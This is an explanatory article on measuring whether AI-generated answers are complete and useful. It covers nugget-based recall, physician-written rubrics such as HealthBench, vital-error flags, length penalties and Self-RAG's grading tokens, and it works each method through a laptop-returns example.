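Models can propose far more nuggets than any answer should contain. Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing among them for reports based on news articles. Their software, DoGMaTiQ, has a model summarise each document and write up to six question-and-answer pairs from the summary. The software then merges questions that mean the same thing. For example, "What is the Statue of Liberty's height?" (305 feet) and "How tall is the Statue of Liberty?" (93 metres) become one question with two acceptable answers. A list of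 statements might well count them as two facts.

Finally, the software keeps 20 nuggets for each topic, since people's own lists usually have between 10 and 30. Li and colleagues tried choosing the 20 by how often they appeared in the documents, at random, and by how well they did on 19 criteria. These include how vital a nugget is, how clear it is, and how well it fits the asker's goal, role and background. A classifier learned how to weigh the criteria from human-written nuggets. For each method, the researchers ranked 59 systems by how many of the nuggets their reports covered, then compared that ranking with the one that human-written nuggets produced.

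| How DoGMaTiQ chose the 20 nuggets | Rank correlation with the human-written list |
|---|---|
| 19 criteria | 0.90 |
| At random | 0.74 |
| Most frequent | 0.69 |

Frequency did no better than chance. Li and colleagues point out that a fact can be essential even if only a few documents mention it. For example, a shop may state its refund rule on a single page.

The advantage of the 19 criteria disappeared when a different model, Llama 3.3, wrote the nuggets (0.47, against 0.51 for a random choice). Li and colleagues suspect circularity. Ten of the 59 systems used Crucible, a report writer that Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Crucible also has Llama write nuggets and builds its reports around them, so those reports were likely to match a list that Llama had written in much the same way. A developer should keep the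 grading list away from the system being graded, or the score may rise without any benefit to the people asking.

Even good lists differ a lot on any single question. For a topic about the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues paired ten human-written nuggets with the closest ones from DoGMaTiQ. Only two pairs required the same information, although the other eight covered many of the same subjects. They treat this as normal, because people also disagree about which facts are central, and they rely on averages over many topics. If a shop tests its system on one question about returns, the score will depend as much on the list as on the system.

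### Working out what is missing from a set of documents

Dejl and colleagues don't fix a list in advance. They start with a set of texts that they assume contains all the key information, and work out for each answer which relevant facts it covers and which it misses:

comprehensiveness = facts covered ÷ (facts covered + facts missing)

They tested three ways of finding the two sets of facts:

- **Comparing statements.** A model breaks the answer and the documents into single statements, discards irrelevant ones and checks which statements follow from which. A fact counts as covered if something in the answer implies it.
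- **Comparing answers to questions.** A model writes questions about the material, answers each one from the documents and again from the answer under test, then compares the replies.
- **Asking directly.** A model receives the question, the documents and the answer in one prompt and lists what the answer covers and what it misses.

Comparing statements takes a lot of computation. For an answer with 20 statements and documents with 100, it needs 2 × 20 × 100 + 100 × 99 = 13,900 comparisons. It was also the least reliable of the three methods. People checked 50 outputs from each method and found that 48% were fully correct for comparing statements, 66% for comparing answers to questions and 88% for asking directly. However, the results of asking directly depended more on the model used, and this method sometimes failed to match differently worded facts in long documents.

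How finely the documents are divided into facts also affects the score. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, the answers of one model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.71 when the evaluator compared replies to questions and 0.83 when it asked directly. Dejl and colleagues think the first method divided the documents into more and smaller facts, so there were more for an answer to omit. A completeness score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the list of facts used to calculate it.

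These methods filter facts by relevance but then count them all equally, so an answer loses as many marks for omitting the five working days as for omitting the 70% rule. They also treat the documents as correct, so if the shop's old policy is still among its help pages, an answer will lose marks for correctly leaving out the 60-day limit.

### Rubrics written by physicians

Experts can write the list from their own knowledge instead. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench and that it has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion belongs to one of five groups, or axes, and carries between −10 and +10 points. To score an answer,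 the evaluator adds up the points for every criterion it meets, divides by the total positive points available and raises any negative result to 0.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example. A user says that a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The answer recommends fluids and more clotting factor but never tells the user to call for help. Four of the criteria were:

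| Criterion | Points available | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

On these criteria alone, the answer gets −3 points out of a possible 25, so it scores 0. The physicians in effect counted one omission twice, as a missed reward and as a penalty. That is a reasonable way to make an omission outweigh several minor strengths, provided the rubric's author intends it.

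The assistant in the example is DR. INFO, a RAG system sold by the researchers' own company. They tested it on the 1,000 hardest conversations:

| Axis | What the criteria check | DR. INFO |
|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | Is the answer clear and suited to the reader? | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | Is it correct, and open about uncertainty? | 0.73 |
| Instruction following | Does it do what the user asked? | 0.71 |
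| Context awareness | Does it fit the user's situation, and ask for details when necessary? | 0.62 |
| Completeness | Does it include all the essential information? | 0.58 |

Completeness was the weakest axis, and work on Japanese versions of the benchmark found a similar weakness. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), completeness accounts for 442 of 1,021 criteria, more than any other axis, and for most of the severe penalties (8 to 10 points). *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) describes a Japanese model's reply to a user with sickle cell anaemia who asked about pain relief. The model correctly suggested common painkillers but didn't explain how to recognise a pain crisis, the complication the user most needed to watch for.

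A later version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), its score is adjusted for length. Such an adjustment matters whenever answers are scored against a list of facts, because a long answer that includes every possible point will meet more criteria than a short one with well-chosen points.

Rubrics like these take a lot of work to write. For ClinConsensus, physicians spent roughly 8 to 16 hours writing each case and its 30 criteria, and another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. The reasons for the points assigned to each criterion can also be unclear. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for weighting each criterion by hand without a transparent rationale, and proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead. A guideline gives each criterion a source that others can check, though it may not cover much of what worries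 a particular patient.

Experts may also list more than they would write themselves. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of their cases, and a separate group graded the answers. The physicians met only 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. Their score may be low partly because the researchers had removed cases on which language models scored above 50%, leaving the harder ones, and because most of these physicians were still residents. Still, a score of 50% on such a list does not mean that an answer contains half of what a competent doctor would say. Zheng and colleagues use the physicians' average as a threshold and give no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 criteria.

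### Why a human reference answer is a poor key

Comparing generated answers with a single expert-written answer can be unreliable, because the expert's answer may itself omit or misstate facts. Researchers commonly use this method to score AI-written clinical notes, drawing on public collections that pair simulated consultations with notes by clinicians. Fox and colleagues had a language model check 98 of these reference notes against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, which could change how a reader understands or treats the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some notes turned a doctor's guess into a certainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

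The 100% figure depends on a single model that applied a strict standard, and the notes in one of the collections are brief by design. Fox and colleagues acknowledge both points, and that a concise note can legitimately leave things out. The audit is therefore weak evidence that clinicians keep poor records. But even a harmless omission is a problem in a reference answer, because an evaluator who relies on it can't penalise a generated answer for omitting the same fact.

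Fox and colleagues made their own keys from the transcripts. For each consultation, a model that had not seen any note wrote a fact sheet with three lists:

- facts that a correct and complete note must contain, each with a short quotation from the transcript as evidence
- false claims that a note might plausibly make
- points in the conversation where a note-writer could easily go wrong

Three further model calls checked the sheet. One looked for facts the transcript didn't support, one for trivia and important gaps, and one for information that could only have come from somewhere else. The researchers allowed one round of corrections and discarded sheets that still had serious problems. (With their first set of instructions, they had to discard 19 of 57 sheets for one collection, largely because the model turned garbled speech into confident facts or padded the list with small talk. Several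 rounds of fixes reduced this to 4.)

The researchers tested the method on consultations they had scripted themselves, for which they already had fact sheets. Without seeing those sheets, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts. It also listed too many facts as required, averaging 42 per consultation compared with the human authors' 24. A second pass, which separated core facts from background, brought the averages down to between 25 and 33. Models seem to be good at finding facts that might belong on the list but worse at leaving out unimportant ones, so the evaluator still has to decide what is important.

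### Getting graders to agree on what is important

An unweighted list can hide the most important omissions. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites work by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered many administrative and communication items but often left out safety-critical ones, such as when to seek emergency care. Labeling facts as "vital" or "okay" helps only if different graders would give the same fact the same label.

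Fox and colleagues first had two models grade 171 items as critical, supporting or peripheral without any written rules. The models agreed on 66% of them. That sounds tolerable, but graders who call most items critical will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if each gave out their usual mix of grades at random. Here it is about 58.7%, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.587) ÷ (1 − 0.587), or 0.177. The models achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement over chance. Their disagreements also ran mostly in one direction. One model graded 52 items as supporting, and the other graded 37 of those as critical.

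The researchers then wrote a rubric with examples of each grade and four questions to ask in order:

1. Would a competent clinician reading the note plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. Does the error remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk, such as a missing allergy? If so, it is critical.
3. Does it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is supporting.
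4. If none of these applies, it is peripheral.

A grader who is still undecided between two grades takes the lower one. With the rubric, kappa rose to 0.662. Fox and colleagues caution that the rubric wasn't the only thing that changed. The first comparison used two generations of the same model family, while the second used models from different families and a larger set of 683 items. When they applied the rubric to the original type of comparison, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for much, but not necessarily all, of the improvement.

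Agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. The rubric made one model family grade more severely, raising its share of critical grades from 51% to 64%. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, graded 32 findings between them. They matched the rubric's grades on 25 and were never more than one grade away, which is some reassurance, though the sample is small. The company behind the study also sells evaluation tools, and it has published the rubric and the grades for others to check.

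The first question in the rubric is close to the test for a decisive omission, and it carries over easily to other subjects.

### When the asker's situation is unknown

Whether a fact is vital can depend on the customer. The 70% rule matters only to customers who have opened the box or might open it, and the question "Can I return a laptop?" doesn't indicate whether the customer is one of them.

One solution is for the answer to state the condition. One of the general criteria that Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians covers answers about possible emergencies. If the system doesn't ask for missing details, it should explain what to do in each case, for example that a small rash alone can wait but a rash with difficulty breathing needs immediate care. The laptop answer can state its condition briefly, as in "70% if you have opened it."

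The system can also ask the user for missing details, and HealthBench has a category of conversations that test whether a model does this. Asking makes sense when there are too many possible situations to cover or when they call for very different advice. Under Zheng and colleagues' criteria, though, the system shouldn't ask for details that won't affect the advice, and it shouldn't withhold everything it could safely say in the meantime. Evaluators also have to plan for questions, because a reply such as "Have you opened the box?" contains no nuggets and would score zero. The simplest remedy is to supply the customer's reply and grade the answer that follows.

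Alternatively, the evaluator can write the list for several kinds of asker and mark which nuggets are vital to each. If the question doesn't identify the asker, a nugget counts as vital if it is vital to any group that is large enough, or has enough to lose, to justify the extra words. In the returns policy example, customers with opened boxes are clearly such a group.

### The five nuggets in the returns policy

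The evaluator starts with the shop's current policy and removes any old versions from the help pages. The question has several parts: whether the customer can return the laptop and by what date, how much money they will get back and when, and what they have to do.

Suppose two models propose nuggets. One writes "Returns close after 30 days" and the other writes "Customers have 30 days to return a laptop." These merge into one nugget. One of the models also writes "Opened laptops get a 70% refund with proof of purchase." A human editor splits this in two, because an answer could give the percentage but omit the proof-of-purchase requirement. For each fact, the editor then considers what could happen to a customer who didn't know it.

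| Question | Answer | If the customer doesn't know | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do customers have to return a laptop? | 30 days | They may come too late and get nothing | Vital |
| How much does the shop refund if the box is open? | 70% of the price | They may open a £1,000 laptop and lose £300 | Vital |
| What must the customer show? | Proof of purchase | The shop may turn them away | Vital |
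| Where can they return it? | Any branch | They may travel further than they need to | Okay |
| How long does the refund take? | Five working days | They may wonder where their money is | Okay |

The label for "any branch" is debatable, since a customer who lives far from the shop where they bought the laptop might give up on returning it. Most customers would manage without the fact, though, and Fox and colleagues' rule for close cases gives it the lower label. If the shop later raises the refund for opened laptops to 80%, the editor only has to change one answer in the table before running the same test again.

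## Scoring an answer against the list

Once the list exists, someone has to read each answer and decide which nuggets it contains. People did this by hand until Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) introduced an automatic measure called POURPRE, modelled on the automatic scoring of machine translation and summaries. Language models now do much of the work. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe how AutoNuggetizer uses GPT-4o for it. The model receives the question, the answer and up to ten nuggets at a time, and gives each nugget one of three labels:

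- full support, if the answer states the whole nugget
- partial support, if the answer states some of it
- no support, if the answer doesn't state it at all

("Support" here means that the answer contains the nugget. It has nothing to do with whether a source backs up the answer.)

The model matches nuggets to an answer by meaning rather than exact wording. One test question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, and one answer said that they captured people inland and sold them to European traders for economic benefits. GPT-4o rated the nugget that rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans as fully supported. It rated the nugget that they exchanged slaves for firearms as partially supported, presumably because the answer mentioned economic benefits but not firearms. It rated the nugget that rulers waged wars to capture more slaves as unsupported.

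### Three ways to turn the labels into a score

Pradeep and colleagues calculate two scores from the labels:

strict vital recall = vital nuggets with full support ÷ all vital nuggets

strict overall recall = nuggets with full support ÷ all nuggets

"Strict" means partial support earns nothing. Suppose an answer tells the laptop customer, "You'll get some of your money back if you have opened it." That partly states the 70% rule, and the customer at least knows to ask, but they can't tell whether they would lose £10 or £300, so it seems right to withhold the mark. Half marks would also let two vague statements count as much as one clear one.

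At TREC 2025, where the questions had several parts, Upadhyay and colleagues added a third score:

coverage = parts of the question with at least one fully supported nugget ÷ all parts

The laptop question has three parts. The 30-day limit belongs to the part about whether the customer can return the laptop. The 70% rule and the five working days belong to the part about money, and the proof of purchase and the choice of branch belong to the part about what to do.

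Answer B adds the refund rule to Answer A: "You can return a laptop within 30 days at any branch. If you have opened it, we refund 70% of the price." Answer C states everything except that rule: "Yes. Bring it to any branch within 30 days with your proof of purchase. Your refund will take five working days."

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (vital) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
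| 70% refund if opened (vital) | No | Yes | No |
| Proof of purchase (vital) | No | No | Yes |
| Any branch (okay) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Five working days (okay) | No | No | Yes |
| Strict vital recall | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Strict overall recall | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Coverage of the question's parts | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Answer C has the highest overall recall and full coverage, but it still misleads the customer who has opened the box. They will arrive on time with their receipt, expecting £1,000. Answer C may be more misleading than Answer A, because its apparent thoroughness gives the customer less reason to suspect a catch.

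Coverage is the least strict of the three scores. Answer C gets credit for the part about money because it says when the refund will arrive, even though it doesn't say how much it will be. The same thing probably happens at TREC. When people did the matching in 2025, the best system covered 70% of the parts of the questions but fully stated only 39% of the vital nuggets. Coverage shows which subjects an answer leaves out entirely, but not whether the answer gave the customer the fact they needed on each one.

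Strict vital recall is better because okay nuggets can't make up for missing vital ones. An answer with only the three vital facts would score 3/3 on vital recall but 3/5 overall, which is lower than Answer C's overall score. However, vital recall gives Answers B and C the same score because each leaves out one vital fact. The omissions aren't equally harmful, since a customer who forgets the receipt can usually go home and fetch it, but one who has opened the box can't undo that.

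### Giving important nuggets more weight

One response is to weight the nuggets, as Wu and colleagues do when they weight medical omissions by severity. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have an LLM judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them into a single importance score. Then:

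weighted recall = importance of the facts that the answer covers ÷ importance of all the facts on the list

Suppose the 30-day limit and the 70% rule each have an importance of 1, proof of purchase has 0.75, and the two okay nuggets have 0.25 each, for a total of 3.25. Answers B and C each cover 2.25 of that, so both score 0.69. Weighting removes Answer C's undeserved lead over Answer B, but 0.69 still looks fairly good for an answer that could cost someone £300.

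No choice of weights solves this completely. Any average lets other facts make up for an omission, but the proof-of-purchase rule can't replace the refund rule for the customer. Averaging over many questions hides the problem further. A system with an average vital recall of 0.9 might occasionally leave out minor details, or it might leave out the refund rule every time someone asks about returns.

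### Flagging any vital error

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, propose a set of scores called VITAL, which ignore everything except vital information. Two of them are ratios:

vital precision = vital claims in the answer that trusted sources support ÷ all vital claims in the answer

vital recall = vital nuggets that the answer states ÷ all vital nuggets

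Vital recall is the same as the strict version above. For vital precision, a language model breaks the answer into claims and labels each one vital, okay or less important to the question, without considering whether it is true. A false claim about the refund is therefore still vital. The other two scores are yes-or-no flags for the whole answer:

- The "wrong" flag is 1 if sources fail to support any vital claim, and otherwise 0.
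- The "missing" flag is 1 if the answer leaves out any vital nugget, and otherwise 0.

Answer C has a vital precision of 2/2 and a vital recall of 2/3, so its "wrong" flag is 0 and its "missing" flag is 1. If it had said that opened laptops get a 90% refund, both flags would be 1, because it would contain a false vital claim and still lack the true rule. The rest of the answer can't cancel a flag, so a long and otherwise excellent reply gets the same warning as a short one.

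### Testing the scores on answers with one key fact changed

Wanner and colleagues built a test set called VITALERRORS to find out whether scores change in response to errors in key information. It has 6,733 questions from six existing datasets. Of these, 3,000 have a single answer, such as which tribe Geronimo belonged to, and the rest are open-ended, such as a request for someone's biography. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph answering each question, then made two altered versions, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. For the Geronimo question, the original paragraph begins by identifying him as an Apache leader. One altered version omits that sentence, and the other calls him Sioux.

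The researchers scored all three versions with their own measures and two standard ones. The first standard measure was FActScore, the share of an answer's claims that a trusted source supports. The second was strict overall recall. These are the results for the single-answer questions, in percentages:

| Score | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
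| Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Overall recall | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with the "wrong" flag | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers with the "missing" flag | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

Removing the key fact raised FActScore slightly, and falsifying it lowered the score by only six points. That is about the expected drop, since the average answer contained 22 claims and one false claim among 22 lowers the score by 4.5 points. Any score that divides true claims by all claims will have this weakness, which gets worse as answers get longer.

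Vital recall did much better, falling by nearly half when the key fact was missing, while overall recall fell by less than a third. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions, where vital recall fell from 40.9% to 29.9% and overall recall from 24.4% to 18.6%. This makes sense, because it is harder to say which fact in a biography is most important.

Wanner and colleagues regard the flags as the best indicators of errors in key information. The results support this for falsified facts, which doubled the share of answers with the "wrong" flag, but less so for omissions. The "missing" flag was already 1 for 54% of the original answers, and removing the key fact raised this share by only 14 points. On open-ended questions, the share rose from 87% to 91%, so a developer would learn almost nothing from the flag there.

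Some of those flags on the original answers were presumably correct, since GPT-4o's originals stated only about half of the vital nuggets. But a longer list also makes a flag more likely. If an answer has a 90% chance of stating each vital nugget, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with three nuggets and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, with ten. The single-answer questions had about three vital nuggets each and the open-ended ones about ten. A "missing" flag is therefore informative only if the list of vital nuggets is short and each of them could change what someone does.

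The experiment is also limited by its use of GPT-4o to write, alter and grade the answers. GPT-4o was told to remove only the most important information, but the shortened answers to single-answer questions had 17 claims on average, down from 22. Part of the fall in recall must therefore come from the loss of other facts.

The shop has three vital nuggets, and all three answers in the example have the flag, so reporting the flag alone would not distinguish them. The flag is most helpful when reported with vital recall and the name of the missing nugget. A developer who reads "2/3, missing: 70% refund if opened" knows what to repair and how urgent it is.

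### The score depends on who does the matching

Two evaluators can use the same list and the same formula and still report quite different scores. At TREC 2025, human assessors edited the nuggets for 22 questions and then matched them to the answers of 20 systems. Upadhyay and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 match the same edited nuggets to the same answers. These are the strict vital recall scores for the six systems that people ranked highest:

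| System | Matched by people | Matched by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| uema2lab_B4 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| auto_selected | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-selector | 0.30 | 0.46 |

All 20 systems scored higher with automatic matching than with human matching, by between 0.03 and 0.16. Because the increases were uneven, the top two systems swapped places and LAS-agentic-RAG-selector rose from sixth to third. Kun-Third would have met a minimum vital recall of 0.45 on the model's labels but not on the human ones.

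A year earlier, the difference went the other way. Pradeep and colleagues found that, on edited nuggets, people gave full support in 35.6% of cases and GPT-4o in only 27.2%. GPT-4o used the partial label much more often (18.7% of cases, against 6.6%), and that label earns no credit under strict scoring. Evaluators therefore can't correct model scores by assuming that models are always more generous than people. The model, the questions and the style of the answers all changed between the two years, so it isn't clear which of them reversed the gap. Pradeep and colleagues also had only one set of human labels, so they couldn't measure how much two people would have disagreed.

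Automatic matching is more dependable for comparing systems than for judging single answers. In the 2024 results, a fully automatic process ranked systems much as people using edited nuggets did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for strict vital recall. When the researchers ranked the systems on each question separately, the average correlation was only 0.49. It rose to 0.66 when people edited the nuggets and the model did only the matching. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that their method is inadequate for detailed debugging of individual answers.

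A shop can therefore let a model do the matching when it compares its new system with its old one, as long as the same model scores both with the same instructions. A person should still read Answer C to check whether it mentions the refund rule.

### Why recall rewards long answers

Adding text to an answer can't lower its recall, because the denominator is the length of the list. A system that answered every question by pasting in the whole help page would score 5/5, even though many customers would never find the refund rule in it.

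Longer answers also tend to contain more errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of a model's claims were correct when it wrote biographies of about 100 words, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the longer biography has more than eight times as many false claims.

Longer answers don't always have much higher recall. Jafari and colleagues compared six models on questions from the LongFact set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list, and GPT-4o mini made about five. Gemini's recall was only slightly higher (44.4% to 42.6%), so most of its extra claims didn't make its answers more complete, and its precision was ten points lower (28.6% to 38.6%).

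Evaluators have tried several ways to stop systems from gaining marks by padding. The oldest is to penalize length. Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003), found that people agreed on which concepts a definition should include well enough for her to calculate recall, but that precision was harder to measure. She used the number of characters in an answer as a crude substitute for precision, and the scores still correlated with people's opinions of the definitions.

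A simple penalty of this kind might allow 100 characters for each nugget an answer contains. If the answer is longer than its allowance, its precision is the allowance divided by its length. Answer C contains four nuggets, so its allowance is 400 characters. If the system padded the answer to 1,000 characters, its precision would be 400/1,000, or 0.4. However, a character count can't distinguish padding from a useful explanation that isn't on the list.

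A later approach sets a fixed number of facts that an answer should contain. This is the shortcut that Dejl and colleagues criticise, and it comes from a 2024 factuality measure called SAFE. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same formula, which has the name F1@K. If K is the expected number of facts:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

recall at K = supported claims ÷ K, or 1 if the answer has more than K supported claims

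F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

An answer with no supported claims scores 0. Once an answer has K supported facts, extra claims can't raise recall and could lower precision if false, so the formula discourages padding. But the score doesn't depend on which facts the answer contains. With K set to 4, Answer C makes four true claims and scores a perfect 1, even though it doesn't warn the customer about the deduction. Answer B does include the warning but makes only three true claims, so its recall is 3/4 and its F1@K is 0.86.

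The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues use the median number of facts in the answers of all the models they test, so if the other models become wordier, an unchanged answer gets a lower score. Jafari and colleagues call such targets brittle, because the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question and on how much detail the asker wants. The formula is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets K in much the same way and calls the recall half of the formula "helpfulness", although that half only counts true claims.

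The simplest remedy is a word limit, because irrelevant sentences then leave less room for nuggets. TREC's RAG track allows 400 words. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which systems write reports from foreign-language news, with a limit set for each request, such as 2,000 characters. A nugget counts only once, even if the report repeats it, and only if a cited document supports it. The scoring does not penalize extra information if its citations support it, since a system and an assessor may reasonably disagree about what is crucial. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes the task's successor, which keeps the citation rule and combines nugget coverage with the share of sentences supported by their sources.

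A word limit works only if it suits the question. Answer C is 21 words long, and adding the refund rule as worded in Answer B would bring it to 32. A limit of 50 words would allow all five nuggets and very little else, whereas a limit of 400 would let a returns chatbot paste in most of the policy.

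## Rating usefulness directly

A nugget list takes time to prepare and covers only one question. The alternative is to show a rater, either a person or a language model, the question and the answer and ask how useful the answer is. The rater can score the answer on a scale or pick the better of two answers. This is quick, and a rating can reflect anything the rater notices. But the rating depends on what the rater knows, what they can see and what they take "useful" to mean.

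Comparing two answers can reveal omissions that rating a single answer would miss. Someone who reads only Answer A may not know that the shop deducts 30% for an opened box, but the omission is obvious beside Answer B, which mentions the rule. The method fails when both answers leave out the same fact. A rater who compares Answer A with Answer C will probably prefer C because it gives more detail, and never learn that both omit the refund rule.

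### How Self-RAG separated relevance, support and usefulness

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a language model to write grades for its own text as it produces an answer. The grades are special tokens, which are units of text that the model generates in the same way as words. One token controls whether the system looks anything up. The other three are scores:

| Token | What the model judges | What it judges from | Possible values |
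|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the passage help to answer the question? | Question and passage | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Does the passage back up the text? | Question, passage and text | Full, partial, none |
| Usefulness | Is the answer helpful and informative? | Question and answer | 1 to 5 |

The usefulness token ignores the passages, and it applies "independently from whether it is in fact factual or not". The researchers call this perceived utility, a term they took from a 2023 study of generative search engines. The appendix of *Self-RAG* describes each grade:

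- 5: complete, highly detailed and fully satisfying
- 4: mostly meets the need, but could have more detail or a better structure
- 3: acceptable, but needs major additions or improvements
- 2: addresses the main request, but is incomplete or not relevant
- 1: barely on topic, or not at all

One of the worked examples is the question of who the UK's prime minister is as of 2023. The reply that Boris Johnson held the post from 2019 to 2022 is true, but gets a 2 because it doesn't answer the question. The opposite also happens. Asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model named Sam Harris and gave itself a 5, although the passage it had retrieved was about a different book, Harris's *Lying*. That 5 is consistent with the definition, since the reply looks like exactly what the asker wanted. (The model also wrongly labelled the reply as fully supported.)

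To create the training data, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label thousands of examples for each token, then trained a smaller model to imitate those labels. The smaller model added tokens to about 150,000 examples, and the final model learned from these to write the tokens itself. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's labels for each token and agreed with 95% of the relevance labels, 90% of the support labels and 80% of the usefulness labels. Most of the disagreements about usefulness were between scores of 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5.

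### Choosing between two candidate answers

The system uses the scores while it is still writing. It retrieves several passages, writes a separate candidate for the next sentence from each one, and scores the candidates. It keeps the best two and repeats the process for the following sentence. The scores come from the probabilities that the model gives to each possible token:

relevance = P(relevant) ÷ (P(relevant) + P(irrelevant))

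support = P(full) + 0.5 × P(partial)

usefulness = P(5) + 0.5 × P(4) − 0.5 × P(2) − P(1)

total = probability of the text + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Usefulness runs from −1 to 1, while the other two scores run from 0 to 1, so its weight of 0.5 gives all three the same possible influence on the total.

Suppose the shop has split its policy across two pages, one about when and where to return things and one about refunds. The system writes Answer A from the returns page and Answer D from the refunds page. Answer D says: "You can return a laptop within 30 days, but we refund only 70% of the price if you have opened it." The refunds page supports the 70% but doesn't mention the 30 days, so Answer D has weaker support. If the model assigns both texts the same probability, that term doesn't affect the choice, which then depends on the other terms. The probabilities below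 are invented.

| | Answer A | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P(full), P(partial) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Support | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| P(5), P(4), P(3), P(2) | 0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| Usefulness | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum, usefulness at 0.5 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Weighted sum, usefulness at 1.0 | 2.25 | 2.40 |

With the default weights, the system picks Answer A, which doesn't mention the deduction. Answer D loses because it combines facts from two passages, and the system checks each candidate against only one. If the developer doubles the weight on usefulness, D wins. *Self-RAG* lets developers change the weights without retraining, and they can also discard any candidate that lacks support.

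However, no weight would help if every candidate left out the refund rule. The usefulness token can help a fuller answer rank above a less complete one, but the model has no list or policy to check them against when it writes that token. In this example, its most likely grade for Answer A is still a 4.

It is also unclear how much the usefulness token contributed to Self-RAG's results. When Asai and colleagues removed the support score, correctness on one set of questions fell from 32.1% to 30.6%, but they didn't run the same test for usefulness. Their human annotators checked only the relevance and support tokens.

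### What later systems kept

Some later software keeps all three scores. Code in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems, calculates them for each retrieved passage. An IBM tutorial also has a usefulness token, but defines it more broadly as "overall quality, usefulness and structure". The original model is now used mainly for comparison. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), for example, used it as a strong baseline, although the version it tested was built on Llama 2, a model from 2023.

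*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed grades with written comments. It answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. After drafting an answer, the model writes up to three sentences about how to improve it. If a comment identifies missing content, the model also writes a new search query, retrieves more passages and revises the draft. In one example, the comment is that the answer covers results from only one type of task and should add others. For the shop, a comment such as "say what happens if the box is open" would be much more helpful than a 4, because it identifies what to add.

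### Four current protocols

OpenScholar's evaluation relied on expert judgement. The UK consumer group Which? also used experts when it tested AI tools in September 2025, and it scored usefulness separately. Two other protocols use language models as raters. Comet's *Usefulness*, part of the documentation for the evaluation toolkit Opik, gives the full instructions for an LLM judge. SCORE, a set of measures Shomee and colleagues designed for questions about natural hazards, replaces one general rating with several narrower ones.

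| Protocol | Who rates | What they see | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar | 16 scientists | A generated answer and an expert's answer | Which is better, plus more detailed ratings |
| Which? | Its own experts, including helpline staff | The answer and any sources it cites | Usefulness, as one of five criteria |
| Opik | A language model, GPT-4o by default | The question and the answer | Six factors, including relevance and accuracy |
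| SCORE (specificity) | Several language models, by majority vote | Each claim and the retrieved documents | Whether specific details are present and supported |

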